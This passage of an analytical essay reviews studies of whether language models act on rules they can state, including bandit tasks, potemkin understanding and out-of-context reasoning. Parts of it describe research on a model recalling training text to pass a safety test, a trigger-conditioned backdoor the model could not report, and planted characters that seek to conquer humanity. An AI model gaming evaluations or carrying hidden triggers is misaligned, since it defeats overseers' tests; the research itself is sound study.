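These numbers don't measure the knowing-doing gap. The researchers measured it in the 27B model but don't report repeating the test on a trained one. They say training narrows the gap, but their evidence is that trained models explore more and earn more. Training could have produced both results by weakening a bad habit, without making the models any better at acting on their own calculations.

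Written reasoning still mattered after training. A 2B model trained without it barely matched an untrained model that was allowed to reason. Raising the reasoning limit from 256 to 512 tokens brought the trained 2B model up to the level of the trained 9B model. The model still depended on the written steps, so this training did not compile the rule in Anderson's sense.

Training the model to imitate the rule came closer to compilation. The researchers used the UCB rule to play 32,000 games and trained the 2B model on the records. One version of the records included the calculations, and the other contained only the button presses. Models trained on either version did about as well as the rule. The model trained only on button presses learned to act as the rule requires without seeing it stated or writing anything out. This fits the prediction that direct control comes from examples, although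 Anderson's learner starts from a stated rule.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGuide*, repeated the bandit test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small Alibaba model they had trained to answer questions about scientific papers by drafting a plan and then following it. In games with three buttons, the trained model followed correct reasoning with a correct action 50.3% of the time, compared with 41.6% for the original model.

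These percentages come from a small part of the data, because the trained model's reasoning was correct on only 16.5% of turns and the original's on 13.7%. Guessing among three buttons would be right a third of the time, so most of the reasoning must have failed for some reason other than a poor choice of button. The 41.6% is also not far above chance. If the improvement is real, it is interesting because the training had nothing to do with bandits. The model would have become better at following its own conclusions in general, which in Anderson's terms is better interpretation, not a newly compiled skill.

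### One score for the whole output

A teacher reading what Gemma2 wrote could point to the single line that gives the yellow button an infinite value and explain that infinity is more than 1.47. A person can use that correction immediately without changing the rest of the work.

Reinforcement learning gave the model less specific feedback. Schmied and colleagues treated the reasoning and the button press as one output and scored them together by the rewards from that turn on. Suppose the model wrongly writes that green has the highest value, presses green, and happens to get a large reward. Training can then make the whole output more probable, including the false sentence. If the model instead makes the correct comparison, presses yellow, and gets a bad reward, training can make that comparison less probable. Luck matters a lot because the buttons' average rewards all lie between 0 and 1,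 while a single reward typically differs from its button's average by about 1. Over thousands of games, the luck evens out and useful patterns become more probable, but training never identifies the step that went wrong.

More specific feedback worked better in the same experiments. When the researchers added a bonus of 1 for each press of an untried button, the share of buttons the model tried rose from 50% to 70%. Imitating expert games produced the best results, and it gives the model even more specific feedback: the correct next word or word fragment at every position. The added detail may not explain the improvement, though, because the bonus and the expert games also contain information about what a good strategy is, which a payoff alone does not.

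Wang and colleagues score the plan and its execution separately, which sounds more like human teaching, but the plan earns credit only if the final answer is right. The amount of credit depends on how confident the model was in the wording of its plan. When the answer is wrong, the plan gets the same negative score as everything after it, so training discourages a good plan that the model carried out badly. The main gain was in efficiency, with the trained model needing 31% fewer steps than a model with ordinary fine-tuning, while its accuracy rose by about 1.5 percentage points.

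People learn from outcomes alone too, as patients have to in the Wisconsin card test. But they can also remember what they learn from a correction in words, whereas a model without further training can use such a correction only while it stays in the context.

### When the conclusion never reaches the page

Gemma2 had its values written in its context. In other experiments, a model answers correctly in one place and has to use the same conclusion in another place where it is not written down.

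Nik Khah (2026), in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, built a game in which a source reports whether each choice paid a point. Partway through, the source may begin to report the opposite of every result. One independently checked round shows whether it is lying. The source then reports on two new options, and the model has to say whether the source is lying and which new option pays. If the source is lying, the right choice is the option it reported as losing.

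Two Qwen2.5 models, with 32 and 72 billion weights, chose the right new option only 12% to 20% of the time in games where they had correctly said that the source was lying. Otherwise they chose as if the source were telling the truth. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B chose correctly 37% to 44% of the time.

The models gave these apparently contradictory answers in separate prompts, and each answer had to be a single letter. When they chose an option, their verdict on the source was not in the context, so they had to work out that the source was lying and reverse the report without writing anything. When the prompt stated outright what had happened to the source, about 99% of the choices were right. The models could do each step but had nowhere to write down the result of the first one. This is much closer to Anderson's overloaded novice than the bandit result is.

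The verdicts may also be less reliable than they look. The 72B model identified every liar, but it also called an honest source a liar 38% of the time when nothing had changed and 58% of the time when the payoffs had changed. Some of its correct accusations may come from a general tendency to accuse sources of lying.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, studied similar failures in software agents. They tested 17 fast systems. Most were what developers now call System One models, which pick an action from a list in one pass without writing any reasoning. For each situation, they asked the system separately about the facts and about the next action. In the six most accurate systems, including a reasoning model tested for comparison, 73% to 85% of the wrong actions came in situations where the system had answered every factual question correctly.

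That finding is partly arithmetic, since a system that rarely gets the facts wrong has few chances to act wrongly for that reason. The facts in the questions may also not be enough to determine the action, so Li and colleagues built situations in which they were. The system received four rules in order, an instruction to apply the first one whose condition held, and a history that showed which conditions held.

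JEV, a commercial System One model, answered the questions about these facts almost perfectly, and it chose perfectly when given the facts as a short list. When it had to find the facts in the history and apply the rules at the same time, it chose correctly 79.1% of the time. Adding its own earlier answers to the prompt raised this to 96.8%. In half of its mistakes, it applied a later rule when an earlier one already held.

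Clef, a model from the internet company Cloudflare, had a different weakness. It often acted on true facts that none of the rules mentioned. When the researchers removed these facts, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points to 92.4%. Like the three-year-old who sorts a rabbit by colour, Clef responded to a real feature that did not matter for the current rule.

A failure to combine scattered facts cannot explain Gemma2's choices, because its values were already in the kind of list that corrected JEV. It is more plausible that an irrelevant cue captured its choices. Green's payoffs really are good and are easy to notice, but they should not matter while other buttons are untried.

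The model may also be tracking the situation poorly, at least when it has no instructions to keep a written record. In a household game where agents search for objects, accuracy fell from 72% to 48% for JEV and from 91% to 55% for Clef once the history was longer than seven steps and the object was still missing. Moving the decisive observation up to 15 steps further back made almost no difference, so Li and colleagues conclude that the hard part is remembering which places the agent has already searched. A bandit player similarly has to remember which buttons are still untried. In the UCB test, however, Gemma2 wrote that information down correctly and still did not use it.

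### Information inside the model

A model may also have information that does not guide its actions. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for this in gpt-oss-20b, an open model OpenAI released in 2025, as it moved through a small maze with a key and a locked door. They trained simple classifiers to read the model's position, and whether it had the key, from its internal activity. They also estimated which positions the model preferred from its moves. Then they calculated how much worse each move was than the best move, given that information and those preferences.

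This gap was 0.467 when the model had to move immediately and 0.268 when it reasoned in writing first. But the classifiers could identify its exact position only 13.1% of the time after the reasoning, down from 34.8%. Reasoning seems to have made the moves more consistent with the information without making the information more precise.

The measure is unreliable, though. The estimated preferences predicted the model's move only 29.2% of the time before reasoning and 45.2% after it, while guessing among four directions would be right 25% of the time. Okcu and colleagues also point out that a classifier can find information that the model never uses. They describe more direct evidence from three cases in which the model correctly answered that a direction was blocked and still walked into the wall. As in the game with the lying source, the model gave its answer in response to a separate prompt.

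Their experiments on the reasoning text are more convincing. They stopped the model partway through its reasoning and added a sentence saying that its second choice was the correct move. If the model had given its first choice a probability below 70%, it always switched. When that probability was 95% or above, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the choice only 9.6% of the time. When they instead pushed the model's internal activity towards a particular move, they succeeded in 3.6% of cases, no more often than with a random push.

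So what a model has written can strongly affect what it does next. This fits the Gemma2 example, in which the model wrote that green had the highest value and then pressed green. But a model may choose before it writes its conclusion. In gpt-oss-20b, the preferred move had typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. Where researchers could identify a sentence announcing the decision, the preference had nearly always settled before it, by a median of 523 tokens. Gemma2's false statement about green could therefore be a justification for a choice it was already going to make.

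### Older models and a current one

Most of this evidence comes from small or older models. Gemma2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 all date from 2024, and gpt-oss-20b is a small model from 2025. None of these studies ran the UCB test on a current leading model, so the 64% figure can't be assumed to hold for language models in general.

Li and colleagues tested one reasoning model, GPT-6.1 Sol, a current OpenAI model. It chose correctly in 88.4% of situations. In another 9.9%, it had all the facts right but chose an action that the researchers had marked as wrong. An exact calculation showed that many of these actions were as good as the expected ones: 34% in the household game, 64% in a navigation game and 96% in a cooking game. In customer-service tasks, the model sometimes replied to the customer or rechecked a record instead of making a change the customer had just confirmed, and the scoring counts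 this caution as an error.

On the ordered rules, GPT-6.1 Sol always chose correctly when it was given the facts in a list, and 92.8% of the time when it had to find them in the history. It had all four relevant facts right in only 26 of its 86 mistakes, so most of the mistakes began with a misreading. The model also showed the reverse of a knowing-doing gap in the household game. It chose the right action in 95.3% of situations, but when asked what its next sub-goal should be, it gave the researchers' expected answer only 35.2% of the time.

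## Models that define a concept and misuse it

Gemma2 broke a rule it had just written down, but more often a model breaks a rule it learned in training, such as what makes a poem a haiku. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but often misapplied the ones they had defined correctly. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages that the Russian minister Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

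### A rhyme that does not rhyme

In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When it had to write in that scheme, it paired "soft" with "out". Asked whether the two words rhyme, it correctly answered that they do not.

A person who followed the scheme by interpretation, in Anderson's sense, would recall it, find the line that the new line has to rhyme with, think of a word that fits the meaning, check the rhyme, and try another word if it failed. GPT-4o could recall the scheme and check a rhyme when asked to do each separately, but it did not check this word before using it. A model that writes a poem without reasoning first has nowhere to try out a word and reject it. The failure therefore resembles the game with the lying source, where models could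 do each step but had no room to combine them.

This can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek-R1, one of the seven models, reasons in writing before it answers and did not do much better than the others.

### Three ways to use a concept

The researchers tested each concept in three ways. In classification, the model judged whether an example was a true instance of the concept. In generation, it had to produce an instance under some constraint, such as a game in which particular players have a strictly dominant strategy (one that pays more than any alternative, whatever the others do). In editing, it changed or completed an example, for instance by supplying the missing part of a haiku. These are the percentages of wrong answers on concepts that the model had defined correctly:

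| Model | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5 | 23 | 29 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5 | 39 | 52 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.5 | 38 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27 | 41 | 43 |
| GPT-4o | 26.5 | 38 | 35 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5 | 43 | 36 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 33 | 62 | 52 |
| All seven | 27.5 | 40 | 40 |

Mancoridis and colleagues published the classification rates at twice these values, so that guessing on a yes-or-no question would count as a rate of 100%. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this makes the numbers look bigger. The objection is partly fair, but the doubling does account for the fact that a guesser gets half the yes-or-no questions right and almost never produces a haiku. The post then mistakenly halves all three columns, when the researchers had doubled only the first,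 so it gives the error rate for generation and editing as 20% instead of 40%.

Each model generated only one example per concept, so small differences in the middle column mean little. Some of the labels are also open to dispute. For the psychological biases, behavioural scientists decided which bias each of 40 posts showed. The posts came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. A model whose answer differs from theirs on a sunk cost fallacy has not necessarily misused the concept.

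A second experiment tested whether the models were consistent with themselves. Each model produced an example or a counterexample of a concept and then, in a separate prompt, judged what it had produced. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in only 2%. GPT-4o often rejects its own examples, as it did with "soft" and "out", while DeepSeek-R1 may fail by applying a mistaken idea consistently. These examples may also have been easier for DeepSeek-R1 because they did not have to meet the constraints of the main test.

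In a third, automated test, models that had just answered questions on a topic correctly wrote new questions on it, answered them, and graded the answers. The grades were wrong about 31% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A wrong grade does not necessarily show misunderstanding, though the researchers treat each one as a sign of it. In their printed example, a model correctly says that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejects its own answer. It may have misunderstood what third cousins are, or it may have miscounted the generations.

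### What a definition proves about a person

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that we can expect a person who defines a concept correctly to use it correctly, because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables (the correct pattern is 5, 7, 5) will write every haiku wrong in the same way, and will also define it wrong, so a single question about the definition is enough to expose the mistake.

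They state this formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that marks every relevant text, whether a definition or an example, as valid or invalid. One interpretation, *f\**, is correct. People hold only some of the possible interpretations, and these form a set *F*ₕ. A keystone is a smallest set of questions *S* such that

if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f\**(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f\**.

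A person who answers all the keystone questions correctly must then have the concept right. Language models may interpret a concept in ways that no person does, and one of these interpretations could agree with *f\** on every keystone question but differ elsewhere. A model could then pass an exam that works for people without having the concept right.

The logic is sound, but the experiment also requires a definition to be a keystone for people, and it isn't always one for students. A student can memorise the definition of a haiku and have only a vague idea of which poems fit it. This student belongs in *F*ₕ and passes the test without understanding the concept. The LessWrong post makes the same objection without data, and the researchers concede that a student who can define the quadratic formula may not understand it until they have applied it a few times.

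Educational psychologists use the term "inert knowledge" for knowledge that people have but fail to use. In the 1920s, the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead complained about "inert ideas" in schools. In experiments from the early 1980s, the psychologists Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak had people read about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads at once. The readers then had to find a way to destroy a tumour with rays that would damage healthy tissue at full strength. The solution, which the story suggests, is to aim weak rays at the tumour from several directions at once. Many people did not think of it until the experimenters hinted that the story might help.

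These readers could use what they knew once they saw that it was relevant. The models did not need that step, because their prompts named the concept. Anderson's geometry students are a closer parallel, since they knew which postulate they were trying to use and still misapplied it.

So a person's ability to define a concept is weaker evidence that they can use it than the keystone argument requires, but it is still evidence. In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Eshuijs et al. (2026) describe an imperfect but noteworthy correlation between people's ability to explain a task and their ability to do it. They suggest that language models have both abilities but integrate them poorly, and they call this polyphonic understanding rather than an illusion of understanding. On this view, the question is how much weaker the correlation is in models than in people.

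We can't tell from the study, because the researchers did not give the questions to people. They argue from examples that nobody who understood the concepts would make such mistakes, and they call the combination of answers about "soft" and "out" irreconcilable with anything a human would say. This is plausible for a healthy adult with time to think, but three-year-olds in the card game also state a rule and contradict it a moment later, as do some patients with frontal lobe damage.

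Repeating the analysis with a stricter entry test gives a better reply to the point about the quadratic formula. In this version, a model had to give the definition and also classify several examples correctly. Performance on further examples improved only modestly, whereas most teachers would take a few correct applications by a student as a good sign that more would follow.

### Definitions that have to run

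The 94.2% also depends on what counts as a definition. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) adapted the design to ARC puzzles, in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The researchers tested five models from 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, mostly with little reasoning allowed. To define a rule, the model had to write a program, which the researchers ran on about 300 grids.

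By this standard, defining was among the hardest tasks. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers designed, it was the hardest of the five tasks for every model, with 6% to 25% correct. The easiest was working backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid. The tasks are not equally strict, since a program has to work on hundreds of grids and a backward solution on only one. Still, a loose definition in prose may be marked correct in one study and fail in the other.

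Beger and colleagues also report that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model had written a correct program but gave a wrong answer on another task, the answer agreed with the program only 21.1% of the time. This low agreement mostly follows from the definitions, because a wrong answer cannot agree with a program that is right about that grid. The researchers counted a program as correct if it passed the original examples, so the 21.1% presumably comes from programs that passed them but differed from the intended rule on other grids. The rate at which models with a correct program give a wrong answer would be more informative.

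Their repeated runs suggest that ordinary unreliability explains part of the gap. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 185 of 400 older puzzles in one run and on 188 in the next, but it passed all five on only 146 puzzles both times. On 20 puzzles that it had once passed completely, trying one kind of task five times exposed a failure in 20.2% of trials, while trying five different kinds once each exposed one in 25.5%. On these puzzles, then, much of the apparent inability to carry a rule from one use to another would show up without any change of task.

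### The Hotelling market again

In the Hotelling experiment of *Scaffolding the Strategist*, models often failed to carry out strategies they had described. Each percentage for a condition rests on only 27 answers (three questions, three wordings, three repetitions). Without help, GPT-5-mini gave 10 correct descriptions and 5 correct actions. In the condition reported to close the gap, it gave 7 of each. Correct actions rose by only two, and the rest of the gap closed because correct descriptions fell by three.

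The questions also make it hard to tell what counts as carrying out a strategy. In one of them, the model runs a café and has to work out from a table how a rival has changed its strategy. Customers go wherever the price plus the squared walking distance in kilometres is lowest. In the last round, the model's café charges $35 and the rival charges $21. Even for a customer at the model's own door, the walk adds only 0.18 to the rival's price, so every customer should go to the rival. Yet the table gives the model's café a quarter of the market. A model that applied the stated rule exactly would have to conclude that the data were impossible.

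The researchers varied the prompt, and GPT-5-mini did best when it had to state general principles, derive predictions from them, and only then decide. This prompt in effect forces the model to interpret the rules. Across all eight questions in the study, it raised GPT-5-mini's average score by 0.31 on a ten-point scale and lowered GPT-4.1-mini's by 0.40. Anderson's theory allows for a learner who interprets rules badly, but it did not predict which model would benefit. The researchers take their distinction between knowing that something is so and knowing how to do something from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, and their experiment does not depend on Anderson's account of how one becomes the other.

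### A predicted drop that disappeared

*InvestPhilBench* starts from Anderson's account of skill learning. It argues that a learner compiles facts into a skill by applying them, which training on text cannot provide. It therefore predicts that models will know an investor's principles better than the order of the investor's checks and what follows from each one. Buffett, for example, first checks whether he understands the business, and he has put pharmaceuticals outside his competence. A model that applies his method to a drug company should stop at that check, and it fails if it goes on to discuss the share price.

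The argument accounts only for the statements of rules in training text, which also contains worked examples. Developers also train many current models on scored attempts at tasks.

The prediction itself did not hold up. In an early trial with four older models, scores fell by 16 percentage points between questions about what a principle means in practice and questions that asked for a whole sequence of checks. With four newer models, they rose slightly:

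| Model | Principle | Sequence of checks | New case | Sequence, check by check | New case, check by check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.916 | 0.932 | 0.952 | 0.770 | 0.574 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.867 | 0.906 | 0.806 | 0.774 | 0.597 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.638 | 0.677 | 0.651 | 0.768 | 0.620 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.381 | 0.421 | 0.380 | 0.501 | 0.405 |

The first three columns are overall ratings by another language model. The last two come from a stricter method that scores each check for its name, its verdict and the evidence it needs. The researchers accept that the drop has disappeared, but argue that the deficit still shows in the difference between the overall and strict scores. But that difference compares two ways of marking rather than two kinds of knowledge. They didn't apply the strict method to the questions about principles, so nobody knows whether those scores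 would have fallen too.

Listing an investor's checks in order is also declarative knowledge in Anderson's sense, since the model only has to recite the procedure, not use it. The comparison closest to his theory is between the last two columns, where every model did worse when it had to apply the checks to a new case. The models may have real difficulty applying the checks, but this result rests on 12 new cases, which may have been harder.

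A small pilot with two other, unnamed models suggests that some of the failures come from missing facts. On four questions about reconstructing or applying a method, putting the relevant source in the prompt raised one model's score from 0.585 to 0.784 and the other's from 0.770 to 0.805. Practice alone would not fix failures of this kind, because a learner has to know a rule before practice can turn it into a skill.

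### Explaining the gap or naming it

Anderson's theory attributes a lack of skill to too little practice, but neither the Hotelling study nor *InvestPhilBench* varied how much practice a model had, so neither can test that explanation. Their results are consistent with it, but hard arithmetic, missing information or inconsistent marking could explain them equally well, so calling them a declarative-procedural gap only describes them.

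The term "procedural knowledge" is used loosely. *Meta-Cognitive Analysis* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2024) even applies it to a written plan included in the prompt.

Eshuijs et al. list four possible faults in a model that explains a task but fails at it. The mechanism for the task may be missing, present but not used, used wrongly, or used correctly and then overridden. In Anderson's terms, a missing mechanism would be a production the learner never formed, and an overridden one would be a production that a stronger habit overrode. More practice is the obvious remedy only when the mechanism is missing. Eshuijs et al. point out that the model's behaviour in these tests does not show which of the four faults it has.

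### What a fair comparison would hold equal

Models have practised defining familiar concepts. A model's training text probably repeats the definition of a haiku many times in nearly the same words, but the model has to judge each new poem individually. To make the practice equal, researchers could invent a concept and train copies of one model on it, some on definitions alone and others on the same amount of text with worked applications included. If a lack of practice causes the gap between defining a concept and applying it, the worked applications should narrow the gap and the extra definitions should not.

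As with the children's card game, the two tests would also have to be equally difficult. Both should use the same form of answer, so that a guess is equally likely to succeed, and allow the same room for written reasoning and the same number of attempts. The marking should be equally strict. In one version, the correct definition should stay in the context while the model uses it, to rule out failures of recall.

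People should then take the same tests, including some who have only just memorised the definition. Without the error rate of this last group, nobody can say whether 40% is unusual for someone who can define a concept but has hardly ever used it.

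## Chatbots that were described and never demonstrated

*Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) already ran a simpler version of the definitions-only half of that experiment. It trained language models on descriptions of invented chatbots, then tested whether the models could behave like those chatbots. The training text described, for example, a chatbot called Pangolin that answers in German, but it contained no German answers.

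The researchers wanted to know whether a model could read about a safety test during training and later use what it had read to pass, with no reminder in the prompt and without writing out any reasoning. Out-of-context reasoning is their term for using information from training that does not appear in the context. On Anderson's theory, a description alone should not be enough for the model to pass this way.

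### Seven invented chatbots

Pangolin was one of seven chatbots in the test. Of the other six, Albatross gives wrong answers, Raccoon replies to an adjective with its opposite, and Aardvark replies to the name of a country with its international calling code. Kakapo picks out the name in a message, Narwhal judges whether a text is positive or negative, and Quokka replies to everything with "I am helpful, harmless, and honest". The test prompt named a chatbot, quoted a question such as "What's the weather like?", and left the model to write the chatbot's reply.

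The researchers trained GPT-3-175B, the largest version of a model OpenAI released in 2020, on 300 identical copies of each description. The model then gave the right kind of reply at most 6% of the time, compared with 2% before training. They attributed this difference to noise in the automatic marking.

They then replaced the copies with 300 paraphrases of each description, such as "Want German? Talk to Pangolin", and checked by hand that none contained an example of the task. Varying the wording raised accuracy to 17%, a partial success where the copies had failed.

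Accuracy rose further, to about 37%, when the training text also included 50 demonstrations for each of three other chatbots. In one demonstration, the model first writes the thought that it is Oryx and so must respond in French, and then does so. The demonstrations show how to interpret a description, by recalling what it says about the chatbot and then doing it, but they never show a tested task. In Anderson's terms, they train a general interpretive procedure. They did not help when the training text lacked the paraphrases.

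A German speaker who heard just once that Pangolin answers in German could play the part the next day. The model needed hundreds of sentences and still played it unreliably.

### Reciting the job and doing it

The models learned to recall the descriptions much more easily than to act on them. Even the smallest became about as good as the largest at stating a chatbot's task in response to prompts it had not seen in training. Acting on the descriptions improved with size, but very unevenly. These are the percentages of correct replies from four sizes of GPT-3, trained with paraphrases and with demonstrations of the three other chatbots:

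| Chatbot and task | 0.4 billion weights | 1.3 billion | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quokka: fixed sentence | 60 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
| Raccoon: opposite | 0 | 0 | 40 | 70 |
| Aardvark: calling code | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Narwhal: positive or negative | 10 | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Kakapo: name in a message | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Pangolin: German | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Albatross: wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

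Quokka inflates the average because its description contains the exact sentence the model has to produce, so the model can succeed by reciting it. Without Quokka, the four averages are about 2%, 2%, 18% and 25%. The averages still rise with model size, but the two smallest models could imitate almost none of the chatbots except Quokka.

Pangolin, the paper's main example, fails completely in this table. The wording of the prompt may partly explain this, judging from a harder version of the test that split the information between documents. Some documents said that a company called Latent had released Pangolin, others said that Pangolin answers in German, and the prompt mentioned only Latent's assistant. The best model, Meta's LLaMA-13B, scored 9% overall. But under one wording of the prompt, GPT-3 models answered most of Pangolin's questions in German. They seem to have had the information,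 and small changes in the prompt determined whether they used it.

The descriptions also did not have to teach the models any new skill. GPT-3 had seen a lot of German and many pairs of opposites in pretraining. It lacked a link from the name "Pangolin" to an ability it already had. Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that tasks with no examples in pretraining would be a tougher test.

### A bonus for German

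Berglund and colleagues also tested what happens when a model that has read the descriptions goes on to practise. (Another of their experiments, on whether models learn which sources to trust, concerns only recall.) They trained one copy of LLaMA-7B on descriptions of ten chatbots, including Pangolin, and a control copy on the same text without Pangolin's descriptions. Both then went through reinforcement learning on prompts that asked how Pangolin would review a film in one sentence. The reward for a reply *y* was

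*R*(*y*) = sentiment(*y*) + 10 × is_german(*y*)

The sentiment score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for more favourable reviews. The German term is 1 for a reply in German and 0 otherwise. An English review therefore earns at most 1 and a German review at least 10, although the prompt doesn't mention German.

The control model learned to write favourable English reviews and levelled off at a reward of about 0.95, without ever finding the bonus for replying in German. After 500 training steps, the model that had read about Pangolin was answering in German 88% of the time, and its average reward was 9.16. The German replies account for 8.8 of that, which leaves only about 0.36 for sentiment, well below the control model's 0.95. The researchers repeated the training 50 times for each condition, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

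Reinforcement learning can only strengthen outputs that the model already produces occasionally. If a model almost never answers an English question in German, the bonus for German replies has almost no effect. In the earlier test, under a different prompt, LLaMA-7B answered as Pangolin in German 9% of the time. A rate near that would be more than enough, since each German reply receives at least ten times the reward of the best English one. The description therefore only had to make German replies common enough for training to reinforce them, even if the model did not yet produce them reliably.

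This sequence is close to knowledge compilation because the description guides the first successes and repetition turns them into a habit. But as in the bandit training, one score covers the whole reply, so it does not identify the language as what mattered. A person told about Pangolin would deliberately try German on the first attempt and know from the score that the guess was right.

A compiled production no longer retrieves the fact it was built from, and Berglund and colleagues make a similar claim about the trained model. They write that it tends to answer in German even when the prompt names a different chatbot, and conclude that it ignores the descriptions after training with the reward. The evidence in their appendix is much weaker. The use of German also rose for a chatbot described as French-speaking, but by roughly a tenth as much as for Pangolin, and it rose even less for one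 described as Spanish-speaking. They also say there that the model mainly learned to speak German when addressed as Pangolin.

That narrow result fits compilation better than a general switch to German would. The habit works mostly for Pangolin, just as the production for dialling Mary's number works only for Mary. The reward may also have slightly strengthened the general routine of following descriptions. Spanish replies from the Spanish-speaking chatbot rose from 0.01% to 0.15% without being rewarded, but that increase is too small to prove much.

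We don't yet know whether the habit still depends on the fact. Researchers could test this by training the finished model, without new rewards, on documents that say Pangolin has switched to French, and checking that it can report the change. The habit would still depend on the fact if the model then answered in French, but not if it kept answering in German.

### Looking the fact up, or not needing to

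The theory's second prediction was that a model can retrieve a rule from text that only states it, but that the rule will not affect the model's behavior unless it is retrieved. GPT-3 answered with opposites when acting as Raccoon and with calling codes when acting as Aardvark, though it had seen no examples of either chatbot doing so. For each prompt not meant to invite reasoning, the researchers read ten replies per task, and in none of them did the model recite the description before answering.

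Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, Don't Show*, give two possible explanations for such results. A model may retrieve the description while it answers and work out what to do without writing out its reasoning. Or it may have drawn the conclusion during training and have the answer ready. Only the second explanation would directly contradict Anderson, because text alone would have created something like a production.

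The demonstrations of other chatbots support silent retrieval. They contained no opposites or calling codes, so the model could not have learned those tasks from them, but it could have learned to consult descriptions and act on them. The test with Latent's assistant also supports silent retrieval, because no document connected Latent with German. The model had to combine two facts, and the most natural time to do so was when the prompt required it.

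A study of what fine-tuning changes inside a model gives some support to the other explanation. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an open Google model, on four tasks:

- In one, the model repeatedly chose the risky option, or repeatedly the safe one, and then had to say which kind of chooser it was.
- Another made it take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt.
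- A third gave distances and directions from an unnamed "City 12345" to real cities, and the model had to identify the city.
- The last gave inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, which the model had to describe.

The researchers restricted the changes to a single layer of the network. They found that, in the three tasks other than the trigger, the layer had learned to add nearly the same list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity whatever the text was about. When the model had learned to choose safely, the words most closely associated with this vector included "cautious" and "lowering". Steering vectors that the researchers trained directly worked about as well. The researchers suggest that the model already has a general concept such as caution, that many of its processes use it, and that training makes it more active.

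A model changed in this way does not need to look up a sentence about itself. But all four tasks used examples rather than a described chatbot, so the study does not show that descriptions work this way. The explanation also has gaps. Fine-tuning all the layers at once produced almost no out-of-context reasoning in the city and function tasks, and the model failed to report its trigger with every method the researchers used.

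For the city and the function, Wang and colleagues added the trained vector only where the code name appeared. A similar change could link "German" to "Pangolin". The name itself would then prompt the model to speak German, without the model looking up a stored sentence or having a general tendency to speak German. Researchers could test this by training a model on Pangolin's descriptions and checking whether adding one vector at the name has the same effect.

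More recently, in *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B, on 1,000 documents about an invented character with two unrelated traits. One character, Ducky, explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having friends. Another, Quanquer, is fascinated by quantum mechanics and wants to conquer humanity. A third loves owls and acacia trees.

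After this training, the models never showed the trait the researchers were watching for, such as hostility to friendship. The researchers then trained them on 1,000 examples of the other trait alone, such as duck-like explanations of science. The watched trait then appeared in 23% to 93% of replies, depending on the model and the character. Models trained on the examples without the documents never showed it. Training on examples of a related trait instead, such as an interest in chemistry rather than quantum mechanics, produced the watched trait at most 10% of the time.

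The initial 0% is consistent with the chatbot experiment. Berglund and colleagues named Pangolin in the prompt, while Hahm and colleagues asked the model itself questions such as what its favourite tree was. Nothing led the model to answer as the character until it had started to behave like the character in another respect.

Anderson's theory would not predict the later result, because practice at explaining science like a duck should compile that skill and leave the sentence about friendship unused. Silent retrieval can still explain it. On that account, the examples make the model treat itself as Ducky, and it then uses whatever else it knows about Ducky. In a further test that supports this, the researchers took the Qwen model after it had read the documents and, without further training, prompted it to show one trait. The other trait appeared in 45% to 56% of replies, compared with 0%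 in a model that had not read the documents. Prompting does not change the weights, so a cue was enough to make the model use the description.

These results do not refute the prediction, which allowed for silent retrieval, but they do make the comparison with people less close. Anderson's novice interprets instructions slowly, step by step. If a model interprets a description it read in training, it does so within a single reply and without writing anything down, which the theory does not account for. If it is not interpreting the description, then reading alone has changed how it acts, which the theory rules out.

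The characters' traits may have been demonstrated as well as described. The documents included fictional stories as well as encyclopedia articles, and a story about Ducky may well show Ducky talking someone out of a friendship. If so, the documents contained examples of the behaviour, though not as replies to a user.

### When examples point the other way

Meinke and Evans measured how much a description counts when the examples suggest something else. They trained Llama-2 7B Chat, an open Meta model, on conversations in which the assistant advises on broken objects, such as a chair, but refuses to advise on ailing body parts, such as an infected ear. For some body parts that were missing from the conversations, the training text stated in 200 different wordings that the assistant should give advice. Some missing objects got the opposite instruction. Replies began with "Sure" or "Sorry",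 so the researchers compared the odds of the two words:

effect = *s* × [ln(*p*(Sure) / *p*(Sorry)) with descriptions − ln(*p*(Sure) / *p*(Sorry)) without them]

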